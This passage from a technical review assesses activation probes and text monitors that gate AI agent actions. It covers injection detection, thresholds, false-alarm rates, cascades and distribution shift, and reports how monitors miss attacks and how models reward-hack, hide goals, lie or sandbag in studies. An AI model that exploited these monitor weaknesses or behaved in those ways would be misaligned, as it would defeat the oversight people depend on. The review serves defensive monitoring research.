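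The risk probe may likewise respond to the situation more than to the action. In a trading conversation from a different benchmark, it rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account. It rated lookups of company accounts low-risk in its training dataset, so a financial topic alone doesn't produce a high rating.

The study doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that reads the same text, so it can't show whether the activations add information beyond the text. Removing the ten most important features changed 4 of 10 decisions by the tool-need probe on GPT-OSS. But the researchers removed them only from the probe's input, so this intervention shows which features affect the probe's decisions, not what makes the model call a tool.

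*AASE* (2026), from Google, describes a probe meant to gate actions against prompt injection. The researchers trained it on matched pairs to separate the safety signal from topic and style. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections that arrive in tool results, the probe caught all 262 attack prompts on each of seven models, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00.

On the model with an AUROC of 0.88, the probe caught every attack but must also have flagged at least 12% of the harmless cases, assuming that the AUROC and the detection rate describe the same test cases. An AUROC of 0.88 means that when a harmless case is paired with an attack, the harmless case scores at least as high in at least 12% of pairs. Since every attack scored above the threshold, every harmless case that scored at least as high as an attack was above it too. This problem largely disappears on the models with an AUROC near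 1.

An agent can also notice an attack without obeying it. Suppose the agent reads a malicious email, ignores it, and then pays a genuine supplier €900. An injection probe could correctly detect the planted instruction, and a gate that relied on the probe would block a legitimate payment. The rule needs to test whether the planted instruction led to the payment.

The AASE paper reports that its probe caught 88% of cases and Llama Guard 3, a text classifier for harmful content, caught 50%. This comparison probably didn't test injection, because 88% matches the bottom of the range for the paper's harmful-content probe, not the 100% reported on InjecAgent. Training a text classifier on the same injection examples as the probe would be a fairer test of what the activations add.

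### Whether a probe adds anything to the text

There is an argument that activations can't contain anything new. For a given model, the activations follow from the text that it has read, including its system prompt and its own reasoning. Gao expresses this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where O is everything the model has read, A is the activation, and Y is what the monitor is trying to predict. The formula means that once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. An ideal monitor with all the text could therefore match any probe.

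Real text monitors fall short of this ideal in three ways. They may interpret the text less well than the model does, they may not see all of it, and they may not know what the model learned in training. The two models that gave the same denial are an example of the third, since a monitor can't tell from the transcript alone which one was lying.

Gao compared text, activations and the two together on several tasks, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%. These are the shares of target cases that each monitor caught:

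| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

Activations helped most on high-stakes conversations, where the text monitor was simplest and used only words and phrases. On the other two tasks, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. A better text monitor would probably reduce the 26-point gain. On the injection task, which is the closest to an action rule, Gao found no benefit from the activations, though 38 cases are too few to rule one out. In a test on an agent using a web browser, adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.871, which is within the margin of error.

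Hollinsworth and colleagues got a better result for probes on agents. They used 14 scenarios in which an agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful as well. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe on one large Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the harmful task onwards than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model.

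However, the probe and the text monitors didn't have the same information. The probe used the activations of an agent that had read its secret instructions, while the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. Part of the probe's advantage could come from traces of those instructions in the activations. An operator who writes the system prompt can give it to the text monitor.

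A probe has most to offer when a model acquired its goal in training, because there are no such instructions to read. Even in this case, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a simpler method did about as well. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. It needs access to the model's output probabilities but no trained probe.

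Simpler tools have done better in other comparisons too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, on which text-only tools did better than tools that read activations. The review concludes that access to activations helps less than researchers had hoped wherever the transcript already answers the question.

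Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a stronger claim for activations. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks. To find a signal for it, the researchers subtracted the average activation on simple code examples without hacking from the average on examples with it:

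v = mean(x | hacking) − mean(x | no hacking).

They then looked for internet text that scored high in this direction. The results included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and one about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage contains code, which is good evidence that the researchers found more than a quirk of their code examples.

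But both passages only describe cheating, so the direction responds at least partly to cheating as a topic. An agent asked to write about dishonest benchmark results might set it off, which would be a false alarm for a rule about the agent's own conduct.

Goodfire says its probes caught hacks that language models missed when they read the agent's reasoning. If both methods had the same false positive rate, this would show that probes add to text monitoring. Otherwise it is weak evidence of that, because each of two imperfect monitors is likely to catch some cases the other misses. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

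### Topic, intention and consequence

Much of the confusion about these probes comes from using one name, such as "fraud", for three different targets. Suppose an operator had perfect probes for the topic of fraud, for the intention to deceive, and for likely harm. They would often disagree:

| What the agent does | Topic of fraud | Intention to deceive | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises an article about invoice fraud | yes | no | no |
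| Pays a forged invoice that it believes is genuine | no | no | yes |
| Knowingly tells a customer that a failed refund went out | no | yes | yes |

A rule about actions is meant to prevent harm, so it should mostly depend on an action's likely consequences. Those consequences depend on facts outside the model, such as whether a database is live or an invoice is forged. As with consent, a probe can reveal only what the model believes about these facts, and an agent that has misread its task, like the one at PocketOS, may be wrong about them. Where the gate can check a fact directly, by looking up the database or the supplier's account number, it should do that first.

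A probe could contribute most by detecting intention, because ordinary software has no record of it. Intention is also the hardest of the three to label and test. Topic is the easiest to detect and can help decide which conversations need a more resource-intensive check, but blocking actions on topic alone would stop agents from doing legitimate work on fraud or security.

Rules may work better when they are built from narrow concepts rather than broad ones. *GAVEL* reports that probes trained on broad collections of misuse have poor precision, so too many of their alarms are false. It proposes detecting smaller elements, such as "making a threat" and "payment processing", and combining them in rules. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* similarly divides misalignment into 18 indicators and uses probes to detect them.

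When a gate checks an action, it can use facts in place of some of these elements. The tool call already shows that the refund agent is writing to a customer, so the gate needs no probe for that. The gate could block the email if the knowing-falsehood score is 0.7 or more, or if the payment system has no record of a completed refund. The payment check would stop the false email even if the agent believed that the refund had gone out.

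## Thresholds, false alarms and staged checks

The examples so far have used an arbitrary threshold of 0.7 for every probe and action. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists.

Gao tested a probe for injected instructions that had an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. To see how this can happen, suppose a probe scores 100 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. Eight of the harmless actions score higher than every harmful one, and the other 92 score lower. Each harmful action outscores 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an operator who can tolerate only five false alarms has to set the threshold above some of those eight harmless actions, and therefore above every harmful one.

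A change that lowers a probe's AUROC can improve the gate that uses it. Gao took a probe that predicts refusals and retrained it to concentrate on the highest-scoring harmless cases. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals caught rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the earlier results. A version aimed at a 5% false alarm rate did worse than the original.

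### When harm is rare

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million actions include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. This share is called precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the false positive rate. The calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it does assume that the rates measured in testing still hold in use.

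Catching every harmful action would raise the probe's precision only to 1.0%, while cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the precision to 49%.

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain many bad cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the agent failed in 144 of 165 pooled runs, and the detector's precision was 0.97 to 0.99. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors came from safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so a reviewer couldn't find the false ones just by starting with the lowest scores.

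In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an agent under pressure from another agent leaked a secret in about 2% of the test calls. The probe caught 82% of the leaks and flagged 5.5% of calls in runs without a leak. 24% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates but only one leak in 10,000 calls, about 0.15% of its alarms would be correct.

### Many actions and several probes

A probe is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task, just as a harmful action is more likely to get through over repeated attempts. If the probe wrongly flags a share p of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless run of n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

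A probe with a false positive rate of 0.1% per action interrupts about 63% of harmless runs of 1,000 actions. Interrupting only 5% of them would require a rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in roughly 20,000 actions.

Without the independence assumption, as Gao points out, the answer could lie anywhere between p and np, here 0.1% to 100%. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual but harmless task can set off the same probe repeatedly. *Pre-Crime for Agents* set its threshold so that 5% of calls in ordinary runs would exceed it. A typical run in which the agent refused to leak had 23 scored calls, so independent errors would have interrupted 69% of such runs. The threshold actually interrupted 59%. A stricter threshold, chosen to interrupt about one such run in 20, caught only 26% of the runs with a leak.

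False alarms also add up across probes. If a rule requires acceptable readings from five probes, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, it will stop about 4.9% of harmless actions (1 − 0.99⁵). Independence matters less here, because the total can only range from 1%, if all five probes flag the same harmless actions, to 5%, if no two probes flag the same one.

An operator also needs enough data to confirm that a false positive rate is low. One method is to take m independent harmless cases and set the threshold at the highest score among them. The chance that the true false positive rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, an operator needs 59 cases. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000, and for 0.005% it is about 60,000. A thousand calls from one task don't count as a thousand independent cases. Gao had only 23 independent cases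 for one agent benchmark, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

### A robot that warned too often

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar gap between how well a probe ranks cases and how well it works in use. Mahato and Ren tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, on a simulated robot. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe on the model's activations to identify the steps shortly before a failure.

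In hindsight, the probe separated these steps from the rest of each failed run with an AUROC of 0.972. Its average precision across detection rates was much lower, at 0.352, because few steps come just before a failure. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the robot's chosen action varied when the image moved slightly, did no better than chance.

Mahato and Ren then used the probe as a live warning system on runs with a clear image. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from those runs. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps. No new warning could start for the next five steps. During a warning, the robot made a dummy movement instead of continuing its task. Even with these precautions, the system averaged 3.32 warnings per run.

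Much of the noise came from the number of steps in each run. Warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies runs of about 380 steps. The threshold was set so that 5% of steps would exceed it, or about 19 per run.

Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 runs even with a clear image. But the researchers counted warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so new runs could trigger more warnings. The AUROC is probably also too high, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

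### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the probability that an action is harmful is p. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful action through. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop, where C_stop is the cost of stopping a harmless one. The gate should therefore stop the action when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss).

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the same rule for the decision whether to treat a patient. Here are two actions with invented costs:

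| Action | Cost of a stoppage | Cost of a miss | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds | Matching probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that the user can restore | €2 | €20 | 9.1% | 0.999 |
| Delete a live database | €2 | €50,000 | 0.004% | 0.29 |

The last column is needed because a probe's score isn't the probability of harm in real use. Assume that the developer trained the probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and that its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score s corresponds to

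odds of harm = s/(1 − s) × 1/9,999.

At a score of 0.7, the probability of harm is then about 0.02%. This is far too low to justify stopping the file edit but nearly six times the limit for the deletion, so a single threshold of 0.7 would be too strict for the edit and too lenient for the deletion.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a text classifier approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

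Anthropic has also made stoppages less disruptive. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer method, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If a retry cost €0.02 instead of €2, the limit for the file edit in the table would fall from 9.1% to 0.1%, and the operator could use a much stricter gate.

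The formula is less useful for actions where a mistake would do great damage, because an operator would need tens of thousands of labelled cases to tell a 0.004% risk from a 0.02% risk. For something like deleting a live database, it's simpler to require a stronger check whatever the probe's score.

### Two thresholds instead of one

When a stronger check is available, the gate can use it instead of allowing or refusing an action outright. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) works out when to use this third option for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear and safe one, and 1 to asking about a safe one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, since a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out anyway.

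If the instruction is either clear and safe or unsafe, and q is the probability that it is unsafe, the expected costs are

execute: 20q; ask: (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q; refuse: 4(1 − q).

To minimize expected loss, the robot should execute when q is below 1/19 (about 5%), refuse when q is above 60%, and ask when q is in between.

Making harm harder to undo changes only the lower limit. If the loss from carrying out an unsafe instruction is 100 instead of 20, the robot should start asking at about 1%. If the loss is 5, asking becomes worthwhile only at 25%. The upper limit stays at 60% because it comes from comparing asking with refusing, and the robot doesn't act in either case.

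Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and then tested it without further changes. The gate carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, including some from other settings. On the household tests, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an unguarded agent. CATWAY uses a language model's answers, not its activations. A simpler version used only a vote among ten sampled answers, which was often unanimous. Many instructions therefore got the same estimated probability, and with two of the six model configurations this version never carried out a clear instruction. A gate with two thresholds needs scores that are finely graded near both of them, whether the scores come from answers or from probes.

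A probe cascade applies the same idea to an action's score s:

- s below τ₁: allow the action
- s from τ₁ to τ₂: send it to a stronger check
- s above τ₂: refuse it

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in this way for Gemini, with a language model as the stronger check. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the second monitor a fixed share of cases, those with probe scores closest to the median, and average the two monitors' scores. They chose the median rather than 0.5 because their probe's scores weren't accurate probabilities.

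### Misses at the first stage

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms in the earlier example of a million actions. Suppose the gate sends all 10,094 flagged actions to a stronger check instead of refusing them, and this check refuses 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. It would refuse about 86 harmful actions and 200 harmless ones, so about 30% of refusals would be correct, up from 0.9%. The stronger check would run on only about 1% of actions.

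However, the five harmful actions that the probe missed never reach the stronger check, so the cascade can catch at most 95 of the 100. If the stronger check catches 90% of the harmful actions that reach it, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all harmful actions.

The results for Claude Code's auto mode show the same trade-off. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and its second reasons about whatever the first flags.

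| Claude Code auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

By these figures, the second stage let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

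An operator can reduce first-stage misses by lowering τ₁, which requires more checks, or by also reviewing actions that the probe did not flag. In a test on requests that combined images and text, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) used a second model to check every request that the first had not flagged. Detection rose from 88% to 92%, but the second model had to check 58% of all requests. In the example of a million actions, the same approach would require checking 99% of them.

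Reviewing a random sample takes much less work, and OpenAI reviews 5% of the traffic its probes don't flag. In the example, a 5% sample would include one missed harmful action in every four million actions. It therefore prevents very little harm directly and is mainly useful for estimating how many harmful actions the probe misses.

### Choosing the stronger check

A second monitor adds little if it reads the same information and misses the same cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* paired its probe with text monitors that read the same input, and halted the agent only when both monitors in a pair raised an alarm. When at most one harmless run in 20 could be halted, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. The paper recommends a second check that uses different information, such as one that reads the drafted reply before it is sent.

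A person has different information but may not look carefully. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or rejected an agent's commands, including a clearly dangerous one that appeared partway through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

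The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so people guarding their own systems may do better. But the decline over a session is a good reason to put an automated check before the human reviewer. A reviewer who received the probe's alarms directly would see about 105 harmless actions for every harmful one. After the second stage in the example, the reviewer would see fewer than 300 cases per million actions, and nearly a third of those cases would be harmful.

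### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their cascade to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

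z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe outputs 2.0 and the classifier outputs −3.0, the combined score is −0.25, or 0.44 after the sigmoid. The design has no upper threshold, so the probe alone can't trigger a refusal.

The researchers combine the scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In their tests, the probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did about which exchanges were most suspicious. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for those comparisons using the test data, so the results probably overstate the combination's performance slightly.

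From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic it received.

The average computing cost of a cascade is

c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that reaches the second. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the second stage's cost, and sent on about 10% of traffic. Its cost was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on everything. A probe costs almost nothing, so the new cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. This matches the eightfold saving that the paper reports. The paper's larger figure, a 40-fold saving, compares the system with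 a single, less efficient classifier that reads every exchange. The version that Cunningham and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same 40-fold saving and 0.05% refusal rate.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for an older system, but the team's own version of that older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the cascade needed but did not reduce refusals.

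There is only weak evidence that the probe also made the system harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 on the cascade without one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would still have found one weakness or none in the system with the probe about 48% of the time.

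A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a chatbot but could be too high for an agent. If a gate wrongly stopped 0.05% of actions and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 39% of harmless runs of 1,000 actions. An operator who adapted this design for long tasks would need to lower the rate or let the agent continue after a refusal, as Claude Code does.

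## Probe accuracy under distribution shift

An operator chooses a probe's threshold from its scores on test data, so the threshold suits that data. In use, the inputs may be of a different kind, or the developer may update the underlying model. Either change is a distribution shift, meaning that the data the probe is used on differs from the data it was trained and tested on. A shift can make the probe worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, which lowers its AUROC. It can also move all the scores without changing their order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the threshold wrong.

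Suppose a probe for destructive actions has a threshold of 2.0 on its raw score (the sum before σ), and a model update lowers every raw score by 1.0.

| Action | Harmful? | Score before | Flagged? | Score after | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the live database, unasked | yes | 4.0 | yes | 3.0 | yes |
| Switch off backups, unasked | yes | 3.5 | yes | 2.5 | yes |
| Wipe the access logs, unasked | yes | 2.6 | yes | 1.6 | no |
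| Overwrite a live settings file, unasked | yes | 2.2 | yes | 1.2 | no |
| Delete an old test database, as instructed | no | 0.8 | no | −0.2 | no |
| Read a log file | no | −1.2 | no | −2.2 | no |

Every harmful action scores higher than every harmless one both before and after the update, so the AUROC is 1 both times. But the threshold catches all four harmful actions before the update and only two after it. A threshold of 1.0 would catch all four again with no false alarms. The operator might not notice, because the probe still scores every action and the only visible change is fewer alarms.

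Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe for harmful prompts unchanged while Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, went from version 0.1 to version 0.2. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

### The shifts a gate meets

Long inputs can push scores up or down, depending on how the probe combines its token scores. If the probe averages them, harmless text lowers the score, so catching attacks in long inputs takes a lower threshold. If it uses the maximum, the score can rise but never fall as the text gets longer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless text of 5,000 tokens then sets off a false alarm 0.5% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. A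 probe that uses the maximum therefore needs a higher threshold for long inputs.

In a multi-turn conversation, a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Such a conversation may score lower than a single blunt request, which again calls for a lower threshold. But if the operator uses the highest score so far, one alarming but innocent message keeps the score high for the rest of the conversation, and a lower threshold makes this problem worse.

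A new topic or language changes the activations even when the level of harm stays the same. If French text adds the same vector d to every activation, each raw score from a linear probe with weights w changes by w·d, and the best threshold moves by the same amount. Moving the threshold can't fully restore accuracy if the probe relied on English words that tend to appear in harmful requests, because harmful French requests then score lower while harmless ones don't.

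Agent transcripts contain code, tool results and structured data, which may be missing from the training data of a probe built on chat. This content can raise or lower the probe's scores, and it may change which token is best to read. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes that detect malicious prompts on data from unfamiliar sources. On one dataset of email attacks, a probe's accuracy was 71% when it read the last token of the user's message and 29% when it read the last token before the model's reply. On a dataset of directly harmful requests, accuracy was higher at the token just before the reply (65%) than at the end of the user's message (43%).

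Developers sometimes train a lie-detection probe on lies written by people or other models. The monitored model's activations may be different when it reads those lies than when it tells its own. If its own lies score lower as a result, a threshold set using the lies written by others will be too high.

The model itself can also change. Quantization stores its weights with less precision to save memory, and usually changes the activations only slightly. Fine-tuning trains the model further and can change the activations substantially. A replacement model may arrange its activations quite differently, so there is no particular reason to expect the old probe to work on it. If the new activations have a different length, the old probe can't run at all, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

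### The Gemini study

In Google's study of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues deliberately built shifts into the data. They wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included ordinary short requests, harmless questions about security, short attacks, and both harmless and harmful multi-turn conversations. They set the thresholds on validation data that contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks. The test data included every type of data used in training, plus long inputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

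No prompt appeared in more than one of the three splits. The ordinary requests in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. The test set had only coding requests, and the validation set had none.

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. They trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

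The long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long attack contained a harmful request placed before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. If a request contains 100 harmful tokens with raw scores of 5, and every other token scores −1, the mean score is 1 in a 300-token prompt but −0.9993 in a 900,000-token prompt. The second mean is almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

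An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but in a long prompt the other tokens can still outweigh them. The probe computes each token's weight by taking the exponential of a learned score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, for each harmful token and 1 for every other token. The harmful tokens then receive 99% of the total weight in the 300-token prompt but only 1.6% in the 900,000-token one, and the combined score falls from about 4.9 to −0.9.

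Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest token score instead of an average. It has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up their maxima:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, and vₕ contains the weights of head h. A probe that used this rule in both training and testing missed only 0.4% of long attacks, but it also flagged 7.8% of ordinary long inputs. When the researchers trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum for testing, it missed no long attacks and flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs.

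The probe that they selected for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ is its score. A harmful token shares weight with only nine neighbours, however long the prompt is. A single odd token is also less likely to trigger the probe than under MultiMax.

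| Test data | In training? | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of harmless cases flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long inputs | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
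| *Share of attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The rolling probe largely solved the problem of long inputs without training on any. An attention probe trained on long inputs did slightly better overall but took 22 times the resources to train. Multi-turn attacks were much harder to detect. The rolling probe missed 26% of them, even though its training data included such attacks. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

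An overall error figure can hide failures like these. The ordinary attention probe had a weighted test error of 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, but it missed 88% of long attacks. The weighting suits a chatbot that serves millions of harmless users, but a probe used to approve or block payments would need a weighting that penalizes misses much more heavily.

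The rolling probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.0%. A cascade that passed only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash, about 8% of the total, had a lower error than either alone, although its error bars overlap with Flash's and the researchers used the test data to trace the curve of possible cascades. None of the techniques they tried significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

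Like any cascade, this one can't catch an unfamiliar attack that scores below the probe's lower threshold, because the attack never reaches Flash.

### Other tests on unfamiliar data

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes only on text that GPT-4o wrote, yet the probes' average AUROC on outside data was above 0.91. The six test datasets included medical records, mental health conversations and requests to use tools. The researchers had no development examples from two of these datasets, so they couldn't tune the probes to those two.

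Results will probably be worse in use. GPT-4o both wrote the training texts and labelled the test cases, and the researchers discarded cases that it found ambiguous, which an action gate would still have to handle. The best probe had a detection rate of 43% at a 1% false positive rate, well below the 55% of the best language model in the comparison.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) got encouraging results on a much narrower task. They gave a model eight random pairings of a noun with an action word, followed by random filler, and asked which action word was paired with one of the nouns. They then used a probe to try to read the correct answer from the model's activations. If the model's answer differed from the probe's, they treated this as a warning that the model was wrong.

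The probe was tested without retraining after changes to the vocabulary, the kind of filler or the amount of filler. On all six models, the probe's warning still identified errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.100 AUROC. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six. This is good evidence that a probe can keep working under some shifts, but the task has one-word answers and an unusually clear concept. The probe could also keep its advantage over the model's confidence while both got worse.

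Fomin trained and tested malicious-prompt probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary business requests. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

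One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well just by recognising the dataset. To find such shortcuts among sparse autoencoder features, Fomin compared a feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after leaving out dataset i:

retention = minᵢ w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w.

If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.2 when one email dataset is left out of training, its retention is 0.1, which suggests that the feature mostly identifies that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. A classifier built on the autoencoder features had an AUROC of 0.838 on datasets left out of training, lower than that of the probe on raw activations.

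Lies seem to be an especially difficult case. Using the benchmark Liars' Bench (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues found that lie detectors fail to generalise from one type of lie to another. The detectors may have failed because they had learned from lies the monitored model hadn't written. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) tested this explanation by getting models to produce their own lies in 12 settings and fine-tuning them to answer whether they had lied.

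The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, and adding more types to the training data didn't help. A detector trained on one false claim of inability transferred well to another, in which the model played chess badly on purpose, but detectors for factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than probes, but fine-tuning can adjust much more of the model than a probe can, so a more flexible probe probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

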